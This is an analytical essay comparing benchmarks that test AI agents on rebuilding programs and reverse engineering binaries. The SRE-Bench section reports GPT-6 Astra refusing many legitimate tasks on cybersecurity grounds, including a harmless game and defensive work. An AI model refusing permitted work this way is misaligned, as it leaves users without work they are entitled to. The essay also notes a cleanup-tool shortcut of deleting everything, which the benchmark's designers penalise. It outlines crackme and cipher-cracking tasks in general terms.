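In May, GPT-5.5 at its xhigh setting almost resolved 27 programs and resolved one. Fable 5.1 passes 87.6% of tests on average in Anthropic's runs and resolves 7% of tasks in Vals AI's. A model can pass most tests on average and still resolve few tasks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model passes 97% of the tests on seven programs out of ten and 65% on the other three. It would average about 87% and almost resolve 70% of the tasks, but resolve none.

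Part of the explanation is that a replacement can fail many tests and still count as almost resolved. It can fail up to 38 of the 770 tests in the median suite and up to 732 of the 14,645 in the largest.

Every suite also includes some very easy tests, such as whether a certain option exists or what the help command prints, and nearly any serious attempt will pass those. ProgramBench's website calls the average pass rate "extremely misleading" for this reason. The tests at the hard end target lines of source code that earlier tests missed. Many of those lines handle unusual cases, such as a malformed date or an option that only matters in combination with another. An agent rebuilding the program can't see the source code, so it has to guess where the unusual cases are, and a single wrong guess is enough to fail the task.

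This makes the last few per cent a different kind of work. An agent can get most of the way by following the documentation and writing sound code, but to finish it has to look for mistakes in a program that already seems to work, with no failing test to show where they are. The launch models generally submitted their programs before they had searched thoroughly. With more reasoning, GPT-5.5 produced many more near misses, but it still resolved only one task at each of its two higher settings.

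Some of the gap may come from problems with the benchmark. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program passed fewer than 90% of the hidden tests. On the remaining tasks, it ignored any test that the original failed. Anthropic attributes the failures to flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the program has not changed. According to the benchmark's website, however, all the original programs pass their test suites. Yang and colleagues also discarded tests that the original did not pass every time.

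Both could be true, because a test that depends on timing or on some detail of the machine may pass reliably in one laboratory and fail in another. If the failures occur only on Anthropic's set-up, they don't affect anyone else's scores. If they also occur when other evaluators run the tests, even a perfect copy would fail those 34 tasks. No model could then reliably resolve more than 83% of the benchmark, and a resolved rate of 19% would be about 23% of what is achievable. Even a few unreliable tests in the other suites would lower that maximum further.

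## MirrorCode: rebuilding with visible tests and large budgets

In MirrorCode, the rebuilding benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, agents see about two-thirds of the tests and can check their work against them as often as they like, whereas agents in ProgramBench see none. MirrorCode also gives agents far more time and money. Three models that had each resolved at most one ProgramBench task in May 2026 scored between 32% and 56% on MirrorCode when it launched in June.

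### How a MirrorCode task works

MirrorCode's 25 target programs all run from the command line. They include Unix utilities, tools for converting and querying data, bioinformatics software, interpreters, code analysers, and programs for encryption and compression. An agent has the documentation and can run the original program with any arguments, but it cannot read the program. Since the agent has no internet access, it can't download third-party libraries and has to write its own version of whatever the original used from them.

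In MirrorCode, Epoch AI assigns the agent one of six programming languages, so a single program can supply six tasks. In ProgramBench, the agent chooses its own language. Epoch AI has published 22 of the MirrorCode programs, or 132 tasks, and keeps the other three as a private test set.

The tests come from the original programs' own suites, real-world data, and inputs that people wrote with a language model's help. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. To pass one, the replacement must exactly reproduce the original's normal output and error messages, so even an extra space is a failure. Many ProgramBench tests are less strict. For example, the DuckDB test described earlier checks only that one name appears in the output and another does not.

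The agent has a tool that scores its program on the visible tests without ending the session, so it can write a first version, score it, examine the failures, fix the code and score it again. The hidden tests, 34% of the total on average, are used only at the end.

The rest of the scaffold uses a standard agent from Inspect, an open-source library for running evaluations, and gives it a command line and a text editor. When a long run fills the model's context window, the scaffold condenses the earlier history so the model can continue working.

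### The gotree rebuild and the 19-day run

In the best-known MirrorCode result, a model rebuilt gotree, a toolkit that biologists use to process evolutionary trees. Gotree has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go, nearly twice as many lines as the median ProgramBench program. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the benchmark's project page. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

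A footnote on that page qualifies the claim. The best replacements passed 2,000 of gotree's 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing date annotations. No model had therefore solved gotree by MirrorCode's own rule, and the result would count as "almost resolved" in ProgramBench's terms. Epoch AI calls it near-perfect, which is a fair description of the program, since most users would never notice the difference.

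The several replacements mentioned in the footnote all failed the same test. This suggests that the behaviour it checks was hard to work out, in which case extra attempts would not have helped much. If the failures had been bad luck, different attempts would have failed different tests, and one would probably have passed everything eventually.

Epoch AI also describes a run in which a model worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The run shows that an agent can keep working for that long, but it's weak evidence of what the agent can build. *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*, The Decoder's news report on the launch, says that every model failed on every program in the largest size category, so the 19-day run presumably ended without a full solution.

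### Launch scores and the later leaderboard

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (26 June 2026) ranked Opus 4.7 first on MirrorCode, with 56%. The Decoder gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model failed to rebuild a program completely, its version still typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so near misses are common on MirrorCode too. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

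On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as the older GPT-5, but Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as the older Opus 4.1.

Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard that uses different settings, and its scores are not comparable with those from the launch.

| | Launch results | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages | Six for small and medium programs | Two, generally Go and Ada |
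| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time per attempt | No limit | Seven days |

Each model makes three attempts at each of the leaderboard's 30 tasks. Its score is the share of attempts that completely solve the task, averaged across the 15 programs. For example, if a model rebuilds a program in two of three attempts in Go and one of three in Ada, its score for that program is 50%.

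These changes could raise some scores and lower others. A budget ten times as large should help on the medium programs. The time limit could hurt on the large ones, and it would have ended the 19-day run after a week. About half the tasks are now in Ada, and models have seen relatively little Ada code in training.

Dropping the ten small programs probably matters most. If all 25 programs counted equally at launch, a model that could rebuild only the small ones would have scored 40% then but would score zero on the leaderboard. On the same assumption, Opus 4.7's 56% is equivalent to solving 14 programs. If those included all ten small ones, it solved four of the other 15, or about 27%.

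The latest figures are second-hand. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 4, 2026* (2026), a newsletter issue, reports 64% for Claude Fable 5 and 20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with the launch scores, these figures would seem to put Fable 5 only eight percentage points above Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol at less than half the score of the older GPT-5.5, but the newsletter does not give the settings that produced them.

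If the new figures come from the leaderboard, that would explain both oddities. Fable 5's 64% would then be a large improvement on Opus 4.7's score of roughly 27%. GPT-5.5's 44% is 11 programs. If ten of those were small, it solved one of the other 15, or about 7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 20% would be an improvement. This reading is a guess, but it is more plausible than OpenAI's newer model being much worse at programming than its older one. Anthropic has released two newer Fable models since August, so the best score is probably higher by now.

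Any score based on 15 programs is also imprecise. If the 15 are a sample of similar software, the standard error of a 64% score could be as large as 12 or 13 percentage points. In the BenchTalks interview, John Yang praised an early case study by Epoch AI and METR that covered four programs, and said ProgramBench's role was to supply enough tasks for statistically meaningful comparisons.

### Why the same models did so badly on ProgramBench

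Three models have results from both benchmarks. The ProgramBench figures in this table are each model's best on the official leaderboard in May.

| Model | MirrorCode: solved | ProgramBench: resolved | ProgramBench: almost resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 0% | 0% |

Both benchmarks require a replacement to pass every test, so a more lenient threshold does not explain the gap. The benchmarks may also differ in more than difficulty, because the top two models rank in a different order on each. GPT-5.5 had three times as many near misses as Opus 4.7 on ProgramBench but trailed it by 12 percentage points on MirrorCode. That reversal may be chance, since 12 points on MirrorCode is only three programs.

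In an online discussion of ProgramBench's launch, one of MirrorCode's developers suggested two explanations. The ProgramBench team might have failed to get the best out of the models (weak elicitation), or the tasks might be unfair or impossible under the rules. The developer suspected one or both but had not yet investigated. The visible tests, budgets, choice of programs and the way each team wrote its tests are all relevant to these explanations.

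#### Visible tests

MirrorCode's visible tests give the agent a list of inputs worth trying, and Epoch AI says the tests help define the scope of the task. An agent in ProgramBench can try any input on the original program but has no such list.

The visible tests also expose most of the mistakes that the hidden tests would catch. If Epoch AI picks the hidden 34% of tests at random, a bug that makes *k* tests fail has about a 0.34^*k* chance of affecting only hidden tests and so giving the agent no warning. That chance is 34% for a bug that affects one test, 4% for three, and 0.5% for five.

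If a first draft contains ten bugs, each affecting three different tests, and the agent fixes every bug that the visible tests reveal, it has about a 67% chance of passing all the tests, including the hidden ones. If each bug affects only one test, the chance falls below 2%. In ProgramBench, an agent with the same draft has to find all ten bugs by choosing inputs that reveal them.

In MirrorCode, a failing test also shows an agent that it hasn't finished, which gives it a reason to keep working. In ProgramBench, by contrast, the launch models usually stopped too early.

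#### Budgets

Running Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task and $251 on gotree, about 66 times as much. The gotree run lasted 14 hours, more than twice ProgramBench's limit. Epoch AI argues that many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 for work that would take a person weeks, and that a serious attempt needs more.

But ProgramBench had no spending cap, and few of its launch runs hit the time or step limits. A large budget is useful mainly when an agent has evidence that its work is unfinished. Visible tests provide that evidence, so a large budget probably helps more when the agent can see the tests.

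Reasoning effort is a separate factor, and there is direct evidence of weak elicitation there. GPT-5.5 had far more near misses on ProgramBench at its highest reasoning setting than at its default, though it still resolved only one task.

#### The choice of programs

MirrorCode's small programs explain some of the contrast. The Decoder reports that every model could reliably rebuild simple tools such as uuid, which generates identifiers. But ProgramBench also has small programs, including one of 212 lines, and no model resolved even those at launch. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt nearly all of gotree, which is longer than most of ProgramBench's programs.

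Length may be the wrong measure. A reader who commented on The Epoch Brief argued that MirrorCode's targets are mostly collections of standalone functions with little overall architecture, and that models have seen many similar functions in training. On this view, rebuilding gotree, a toolkit with 40 commands and 16,000 lines of code, is closer to 40 small jobs than to one large one. Each command averages at most 400 lines, and fewer if the commands share code.

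The objection has some merit, because a mistake in one command often doesn't affect the others, whereas a mistake in the core of a typesetting system can spoil every page. It applies better to gotree than to MirrorCode's interpreters, whose parts depend heavily on one another. It also explains the gap only if ProgramBench's programs are less modular, which is doubtful for the many everyday command-line tools among them. Nobody seems to have compared the modularity of the two sets.

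Memorization may have helped, since models were probably trained on the source code of many programs in both benchmarks. It can explain the gap only if models memorized MirrorCode's programs better.

#### The tests and their fairness

ProgramBench targets untested source lines, which tends to produce tests of unusual cases. MirrorCode's tests come partly from real-world data and the developers' own suites, which probably contain more ordinary uses. MirrorCode checks each output more strictly, but ProgramBench may have a larger share of inputs that an agent would never try.

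Documentation matters more when the tests are hidden. According to *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a little documentation and a program to run are not enough.

Epoch AI says it knows that its own tasks contain enough information to be fair. A complete rebuild by any model proves this for that program, but no model had solved the large programs at launch, so for those the claim rested on Epoch AI's judgement. It is also easier to check 25 programs carefully than 200.

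Later results rule out the strongest version of the complaint against ProgramBench. Claude Fable 5.1, with some help from older Claude models, resolved 14 tasks in Vals AI's September run. Unless those successes depended on cheating or on memorized material that the launch models lacked, those tasks were always possible, and the launch models failed them for some other reason. If the second-hand figure of 19% for Fable 5.2 is right, the same is true of about 38 tasks. Other tasks may still be unfair, as the undocumented commands in seqtk suggest.

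*ProgramBench Vetted*, from Vetto, keeps the original scaffold and hides all its tests, but it uses a different set of tasks. Comparing scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of unfair tests, since a higher score might only mean that the new programs are easier.

#### What researchers have and haven't tested

Researchers seem to have tested only one of these explanations by experiment, the reasoning setting. The evidence on ProgramBench's limits is indirect, and the number of unfair tasks is unknown.

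Visible tests probably have the largest effect on scores, but that effect seems to be untested. Researchers could measure it by showing the agent a random two-thirds of the tests for some of ProgramBench's programs and leaving everything else unchanged. They could also run MirrorCode with all its tests hidden. If Opus 4.7's score then fell from 56% to nearly zero, the visible tests would explain more of the original score than easier programs or a larger budget would.

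## Small tests of reading machine code

ProgramBench and MirrorCode do not test how well models read machine code. Researchers have mostly tested this skill with small tasks. Some require a model to produce one piece of an analyst's work, such as a function's name or its source code. Others are short puzzles, which an agent usually solves by finding an input that the program accepts. A computer can score most of these answers, but the scores are easy to overinterpret.

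### Names and types

An analyst working on a stripped program has to give its functions sensible names. In *REFORGE*, Koller and Schmidt (2026) tested how well seven language models do this. They wrote 15 small C programs, compiled each at four levels of optimisation, stripped the results and ran them through Ghidra. Then they asked each model to name the functions and compared its names with the originals.

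Their main measure, token F1, splits both names into words and takes the harmonic mean of the share of guessed words that appear in the original name and the share of original words that appear in the guess. This can give a misleading name a higher score than an accurate one. For order_total, the shipping function from the first section, the guess "calculate_order_cost" scores 0.4, while "order_count" scores 0.5, although the function doesn't count anything. "price_with_delivery" describes the function well but scores zero.

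The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. On more than half of the functions, a model's first guess had no word in common with the original name, and exact matches ranged from 1.9% to 7.1%. Koller and Schmidt then measured similarity of meaning to look for good guesses that F1 had missed. About one in seven of the guesses that scored zero were apt, such as "matrix multiplication" for a function called mat_multiply, so F1 is too harsh. But most of the failures were real, since the rest of the guesses were about as close to the right answer as a random name would be.

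These scores may partly reflect the functions tested, not just the models' ability. The seven models tended to struggle with the same functions, and the typical stripped function contained only two meaningful names. Koller and Schmidt call the scores illustrative because the programs are few and artificial. The models are also old by now (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the newest).

Their more lasting finding is about how to compare scores. Optimisation merges and deletes functions, which cut the number they could mark from 220 to 132. Average scores seemed to fall as optimisation increased, but they found no reliable drop when they compared each surviving function with its unoptimised version. Much of the apparent drop came from averaging over a different set of functions.

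Type-recovery benchmarks have a similar scoring problem. Their builders must decide, for example, whether "whole number" is close enough when the original type was "whole number that can't be negative". Koller and Schmidt cite a 2025 study by Soni and colleagues, who found that results depend heavily on such decisions and that benchmark builders often leave them unstated.

Recovering names and types is also an indirect measure of understanding. Spence and colleagues point out that an agent can work out what a program does without recovering its original names, types or source code.

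### Decompiled source code

There are more ways to score a model's answer when it produces a whole function. The simplest is to compare its text with the original. AIMS's *Decompile-Bench*, a Stanford page that hosts one such dataset, warns that its edit-similarity score measures how similar the text is, not whether the code runs correctly. If a model changed the plus sign in order_total to a minus, the text would be almost identical, but the result for every small order would be wrong. A correct version with different variable names would get a lower score than this faulty one.

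Running the code is a better check. Hanzhuo Tan and colleagues tested LLM4Decompile this way, a family of models they trained specifically for decompilation and released in 2024. *Self-Constructed Context Decompilation with Fined-grained Alignment Enhancement* (2024) describes their benchmark, which consists of 164 short programming exercises translated into C and compiled at four levels of optimisation. They measured how often the decompiled code compiled again and how often it then passed the exercise's tests.

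Both measures became standard for model-based decompilers, and both can mislead. In 2026 Liu and colleagues reran 161 of these exercises. LLM4Decompile's code passed all the supplied tests on 85% of them, compared with 81% for Ghidra's. But on inputs that Liu and colleagues generated, LLM4Decompile's code behaved differently from the original on 15% of the exercises, compared with 1% for Ghidra's. Across all the decompilers and exercise sets with supplied tests, 4.9% of the functions that passed them all behaved differently from the original on some other input. In about three-quarters of those cases, the function gave a different result without crashing.

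These exercises are short and self-contained, unlike much real code. For *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) took 23,400 functions from 130 real open-source programs. They decompiled each function, recompiled the result and substituted it for the original function in the program. Then they ran both versions of the program on the same inputs and counted how often each branch in the code went each way. A function passed if the counts were identical throughout the program.

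| Decompiler | Compiles | Same branches taken |
|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays (traditional, commercial) | 58.3% | 41.8% |
| Ghidra (traditional, free) | 41.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| MLM (specialised model) | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| LLM4Decompile (specialised model) | 26.4% | 16.4% |

Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini Hex-Rays's output to improve. Judging by the table, the models' edits broke more functions than they repaired. GPT-4o-mini's code compiled as often as Hex-Rays's but matched the original's behaviour much less often. In one case it replaced an incomplete function call with a call to a function it had made up. The compiler gave only a warning, and the mistake showed up when the program ran.

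The branch test can also miss errors, because a function that returns the wrong number can pass if no later decision in the program depends on that number.

Gao and colleagues also had another language model judge which of two outputs was more useful to an analyst, on twelve criteria such as clear control flow and accurate names. MLM scored far higher than Hex-Rays (1,581 points to 1,162, on a scale like the one used for chess players), though it reproduced the original behaviour less than half as often as Hex-Rays did. These models all date from around 2024, and newer ones would probably do better, but Liu and colleagues found the same conflict between tidy code and correct code in 2026.

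Decompilation errors matter most in security work. Liu and colleagues decompiled 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. LLM4Decompile's versions compiled in 183 cases, but in 25 of those the model had removed the bug, so the input that crashed the original function no longer caused a crash. An auditor reading such a version could reasonably conclude that the function was safe.

*Decaf* (2026) uses a much stricter check, testing whether the decompiled function compiles back to exactly the same bytes. A match shows that the function behaves the same as the original, but it doesn't show understanding, since the nameless version of order_total in the first section might well pass. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) scores readability, compilation and behaviour separately, which seems sensible given how often code does well on one and badly on another.

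### CrackMeBench

Programmers have long written "crackmes", small programs that ask for a password or serial number and exist only for other people to solve. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) turns the idea into a test for agents. An agent receives a stripped program and standard analysis tools, including Ghidra and a debugger, but has no internet access. It must submit an answer that the program accepts, and it gets no credit for explanations.

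For some tasks, the answer is a password or a file. For others, the agent has to write a script that produces the right serial number for any username. The grader tests the script on usernames the agent hasn't seen, so an agent that has worked out only one valid example will fail.

The main set has twelve programs, which David and Gervais generated from their own templates in C, Rust and Go. A second set has eight crackmes by other people. David and Gervais treat it as a rough calibration, because solutions may be online and a model could have seen them in training. Each agent had five minutes per program.

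| Model | Generated programs solved (of 12) | Public crackmes solved (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 | 1 |

David and Gervais report these as pass@3 scores, but they allow three submissions within one run instead of the usual three separate attempts. The difference didn't matter in practice, because all 29 successes came on the first submission and the agent submitted nothing in all 31 failures.

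The agents never gave a wrong answer. They ran out of time, sometimes after they had found the part of the program that did the checking. CrackMeBench is therefore partly a test of speed, and these results don't show how many more puzzles the models would have solved in an hour. David and Gervais say the time limit is deliberately tight and isn't meant to resemble an expert's working session.

The ranking is also less certain than it looks. GPT-5.5 solved four generated programs that Opus 4.7 didn't, and Opus 4.7 solved none that GPT-5.5 missed. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would favor the same model about one time in eight.

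GPT-5.5's score fell from 92% to 38% when the programs came from other authors, under the same rules and with the same tools. If anything, leaked solutions should have made this public set easier. David and Gervais attribute the drop to messier code and unfamiliar input formats. Whatever the cause, the score on one set of small puzzles was a poor predictor of the score on another.

### CREBench

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on encryption, which matters in malware analysis and in checking whether products protect data properly. Its 432 challenges are small programs that combine each of 48 ciphers with three insecure ways of handling the secret key and three levels of difficulty. Each program encrypts the user's input and accepts only the one input whose encrypted form matches a stored value. The easiest level uses unoptimised code, the next uses heavily optimised code,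 and the hardest also disguises the constants that identify many ciphers.

The agent gets the program and Ghidra's decompiled version of it. There are four parts, worth 25 points each:

- name the cipher
- extract the key
- write Python code that encrypts data exactly as the program does
- find the input that the program accepts

Each model had three attempts per challenge, with at most 30 steps and 600,000 tokens, and its best score counted. GPT-5.4 had the highest average of the eight models, 64 points, and found the accepted input in 59% of challenges. GPT-5.2 averaged 59 points, and the others scored much lower. The weaker models earned points for naming the cipher or finding the key, but much less often for the last two parts.

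Partial marks show where an agent went wrong, which a pass-or-fail score can't. When the constants were disguised, for example, the models became much worse at naming the cipher and tended to answer with famous ones. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered AES, the most widely used cipher, 306 times. It seems to have relied on a broad resemblance between ciphers without analyzing the code further.

Agents that succeeded at the third part usually succeeded at the fourth. However, some found the accepted input with code that covered only the core of the cipher, and others never went back to fix code that was wrong. A correct final answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent understood the whole program, even one this small.

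Three human specialists scored 92 on average, 28 points above GPT-5.4, but the two averages cover different challenges. The specialists did only 48, all at the hardest level, whereas the models' average includes easier ones. Since every model did worse as the difficulty rose, the gap on the same challenges was probably wider. On the other hand, the specialists had two hours for each program and could use anything online except a language model. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the human lead may be gone.

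The scaffold also affected the score. Chen and colleagues took the combination of settings on which GPT-5.4 scored lowest and reran the model in Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding agent. The model's average score rose from 48 to 63.

Researchers disagree about how original the programs are. Chen and colleagues spent about 100 hours writing their own versions of the ciphers, partly so that models would not recognise existing code. Spence and colleagues, who built a competing benchmark, count 39 of the 48 as slight modifications of open-source projects. Even a completely new version of AES implements an algorithm that is covered extensively in any model's training data. CREBench therefore measures whether an agent can recognise and apply something well documented, which is useful but different from understanding an unpublished design.

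### AgentRE-Bench and capture-the-flag collections

AgentRE-Bench (2026) has 70 tasks on 13 purpose-built programs, which average 64 lines each. According to David and Gervais, it emphasises questions that come up with malware, such as how a program communicates and with what. Some of the programs have protections against analysis, but Spence and colleagues note that the code for all of these totals just 376 lines.

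Many other tests borrow from capture-the-flag contests, in which security enthusiasts compete to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Reverse engineering is one of the usual categories. Cybench, one of the better-known collections, has six reverse engineering challenges, NYU CTF Bench has 51, and CTF-Dojo has 123. People often publish their solutions after a contest, so a model may already have read the answer. Spence and colleagues consider most of the challenges entry-level.

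*Reveree* (2026) defends these contests as a useful stand-in for real reverse engineering, but criticises the habit of reporting only the share of challenges solved. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on 24 challenges and examined the failures more closely, looking at whether a program's protections had stopped an agent from seeing the relevant code, understanding it or planning what to do next.

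### The problem of size

| Benchmark | Programs | Average lines per program |
|---|---|---|
| CrackMeBench (generated set) | 12 | 36 |
| AgentRE-Bench | 13 | 64 |
| CREBench | 48 | 526 |
| SRE-Bench | 19 | 16,916 |

The programs in SRE-Bench, the large benchmark that Spence and colleagues built, are about 470 times as long as CrackMeBench's and 32 times as long as CREBench's. A typical CrackMeBench program is even shorter than the median vulnerable function that Liu and colleagues collected from real projects, which is 47 lines long.

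The small tests show that agents can read machine code, work out the rule it applies and act on that rule correctly, without source code or help. The serial-number tasks are particularly good evidence because the agent's script has to work for names the agent has never seen.

Nearly all of a 36-line program is relevant to the task. An agent can read the whole program at once, and it starts with the goal of satisfying a check somewhere in the code. In a program of 17,000 lines, most of the code has nothing to do with any given question, so the agent has to decide where to look and remember what it has found. CrackMeBench hardly tests these skills. CREBench tests them a little, though it leaves out professional protection tools, partly because the code they produce often would not fit in a model's context window.

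Mistakes also compound, as they do when a rebuilt program has to pass every test. If errors were independent, an agent with a 98% chance of reading each function correctly would read ten functions without a mistake 82% of the time, but a hundred only 13% of the time. Real agents can catch some of their errors by running the program, so their success rate should fall more slowly, but a test with only a handful of functions can't measure how much more slowly.

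A task's difficulty also depends on more than the program's length. The only generated crackme that GPT-5.5 failed has 28 lines of source code, but it is written in Rust, whose compiler adds a lot of library code, so the finished file was about 27 times the size of most of the others. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports tests on files of about 40 megabytes in which the company had hidden backdoors, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 49% of the time. Those files are much larger than a crackme, but an agent looking for a backdoor can skip most of the code. How well a score predicts performance on a larger program probably depends on how much of that program the agent has to understand. The small puzzles nearly always require it to understand the whole program, which is short.

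## SRE-Bench: reading large, protected programs

SRE-Bench's programs are long enough that an agent has to decide which parts to read, and about half of the binaries have protections that make them harder to read. In August 2026, Columbia University's DAPLab, which worked on the benchmark, called it far from solved because the best of five models had fully solved only 31.5% of the programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since solved 88% of the binaries in runs without the usual safeguards and limits. With them, it scored 82% or 57%, depending on how one counts the binaries for which it produced no result.

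### Five designs and 262 binaries

Spence and colleagues built all 19 programs from scratch, which took reverse-engineering experts more than 5,000 hours. The programs average 16,900 lines, or about 320,000 in total. None of the code is public, so models cannot have been trained on it. In a side experiment with three compressors, agents did much better on a lightly altered public program than on a new one of realistic size.

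The 19 programs come from only five designs: a network protocol, a game, a file compressor, imitation malware and the firmware of a fictional chip. The first four each have versions in C, C++, Rust and Go, and the firmware has versions in C, C++ and Rust. The sample is therefore less varied than its size suggests, since an agent that understands the game in C faces the same game again in Rust.

Each program other than the firmware yields 16 binaries. Eight are unprotected, one for each combination of optimised or unoptimised, stripped or unstripped, and statically or dynamically linked. Static linking copies library code into the file, which gives an analyst more code to sort through, while dynamic linking leaves that code in separate files. The other eight binaries are all optimised, stripped and statically linked, and each has a different set of protections. The firmware has built-in protection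 and varies only in optimisation. Its six binaries bring the total to 262.

SRE-Bench has 1,572 tasks, six for each binary. A binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six. Spence and colleagues also report a score out of six, which gives partial credit.

The SRE-Bench team doesn't release the benchmark, to keep it from leaking into training data, but researchers can ask the team to run a model on it. The team was also careful about what it published. It had a small model try to recover each program detail in the paper from the binaries, to confirm that an agent could easily find it there. Where the paper names a critical algorithm, it gives the name of a similar one instead of the one used.

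### What counts as understanding

In each domain the agent has to produce something that works, and a written explanation of the program receives no credit. The agent gets no feedback on its score during the task.

The compressor comes without a decompressor, so the agent has to work out how the program packs files and write its own. This decompressor must unpack six password-protected archives and restore every byte, along with details such as file permissions and empty directories. The program combines altered versions of six common compression algorithms with a custom error-correction scheme. For each block of data, it tries several methods and keeps the smallest result. Later archives use more of these stages, and some contain damage that the decompressor must detect and repair. Misunderstanding a single stage ruins the output, so this domain comes closest to testing whether an agent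 has understood a whole program.

The malware is harmless and runs in a sandbox, where it imitates six common kinds of malicious behaviour, including ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and spreading to other machines. The agent must write a cleanup tool. The grader plants benign files, some closely resembling the malicious ones, then infects the sandbox, runs the tool and checks what is left. The tool earns a point for each kind of behaviour if it removes the traces, spares the benign files and prevents the behaviour from coming back. If it alters anything that was there before the infection, it scores zero for the whole binary. This penalty stops tools from scoring by deleting everything, a shortcut that Spence and colleagues discovered when they audited the task. File names and locations change on every run, so the tool cannot rely on a fixed list.

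For the network protocol, the agent receives a client program and a few incomplete recordings of its traffic. It has to write its own client, which then talks to a live server. The six tasks range from setting up an encrypted connection to completing a single session that uses every part of the protocol without a mistake. The server creates new keys for each session, so replaying an old conversation fails, and a limit of 64 messages prevents the agent from succeeding by guessing.

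The firmware task also takes place in a live session. Spence and colleagues invented a secure chip and wrote an emulator, a program that imitates it. The agent can send the emulated chip up to 5,000 commands per session. It is told only to take control of the device, not that its score depends on reaching six milestones along the way. Some parts of the firmware look important for security but do nothing useful, and some essential values are in parts that look irrelevant.

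The dungeon game, in which the agent submits moves that trigger six silent behaviours, uses similar tricks. Ordinary features of the game contain the same kinds of unusual code as the hidden behaviours, and some use the same constants, so an agent that searches for unusual code will find many false leads. The easiest behaviour depends on a constant and a counter, while the hardest requires the agent to combine information from several parts of the game.

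### Results with safeguards on

In the public comparison, each model attempted each binary once, at its highest reasoning setting and with the vendor's safeguards switched on. All models used the same tools and simple scaffold.

| Model | Binaries graded | Solved | Share of graded | Share of all 262 | Average score (of 6) | Cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% | 5.55 | $13.50 |
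| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% | 3.69 | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% | 2.58 | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% | 1.91 | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.02 | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.85 | $0.50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.45 | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.21 | $26.60 |

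Average scores and costs cover only the graded binaries. Astra was the best model and one of the cheapest. It took 18 minutes and 61 calls per binary, compared with 88 minutes and 196 calls for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 cost twice as much as Astra and achieved almost nothing.

Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the benchmark's public leaderboard, notes that nearly all the agents used disassembly and decompilation, whatever their score. The weaker models therefore used the right tools but got less out of the results.

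The average scores don't show how often a model succeeded completely. On the game, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of about 3.5 of the six hidden behaviours, but it didn't find all six in any of the 64 binaries. On the network protocol, it completed all six tasks in about two-thirds of the binaries.

### What refusals do to the score

Astra solved 149 of the 181 binaries for which it produced a gradable result, or 82.3%. It produced none for the other 81, largely because of refusals on cybersecurity grounds. If those count as failures, it solved 149 of 262, or 57%.

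The missing binaries include all 64 versions of the game and all six versions of the firmware, so Astra's public score doesn't measure performance in either domain. The other three domains are missing only 11 binaries combined.

Oddly, a game caused more refusals than malware. Astra completed most of the malware runs and averaged 5.72 out of 6 on them. One possible reason is that the malware task is plainly about cleaning up an infection, whereas searching a binary for hidden triggers resembles searching for vulnerabilities to exploit. Nobody seems to have tested this. OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its extra safety checks can stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. When this happens to a developer using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

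The 57% is the more useful figure for a customer who wants to know how often the public version of Astra would finish this kind of work. The 82% is a better guide to what Astra can do when it's allowed to continue, but it is probably too high because the game was Astra's worst domain in runs without safeguards.

Other models' scores also depend on the method of counting, but less. Fable 5.1 drops from 27% to 23% if its 39 missing binaries count as failures. Most of Grok 4.5's missing results had a different cause. Its runs often exceeded its context window. Vals AI counts every unfinished run as zero, whereas Spence and colleagues leave these runs out, so the same run can appear with two different scores.

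### Results without safeguards or budget caps

Spence and colleagues also report internal runs of five models without safeguards or budget limits, a setup customers can't access. OpenAI's models ran in its coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's ran in Claude Code. The table gives results from four attempts per binary at the highest reasoning setting, which scored better than the lower ones. The domain figures combine the separate results for each programming language.

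| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, all binaries | 88.0% | 82.1% | 55.8% | 53.9% |
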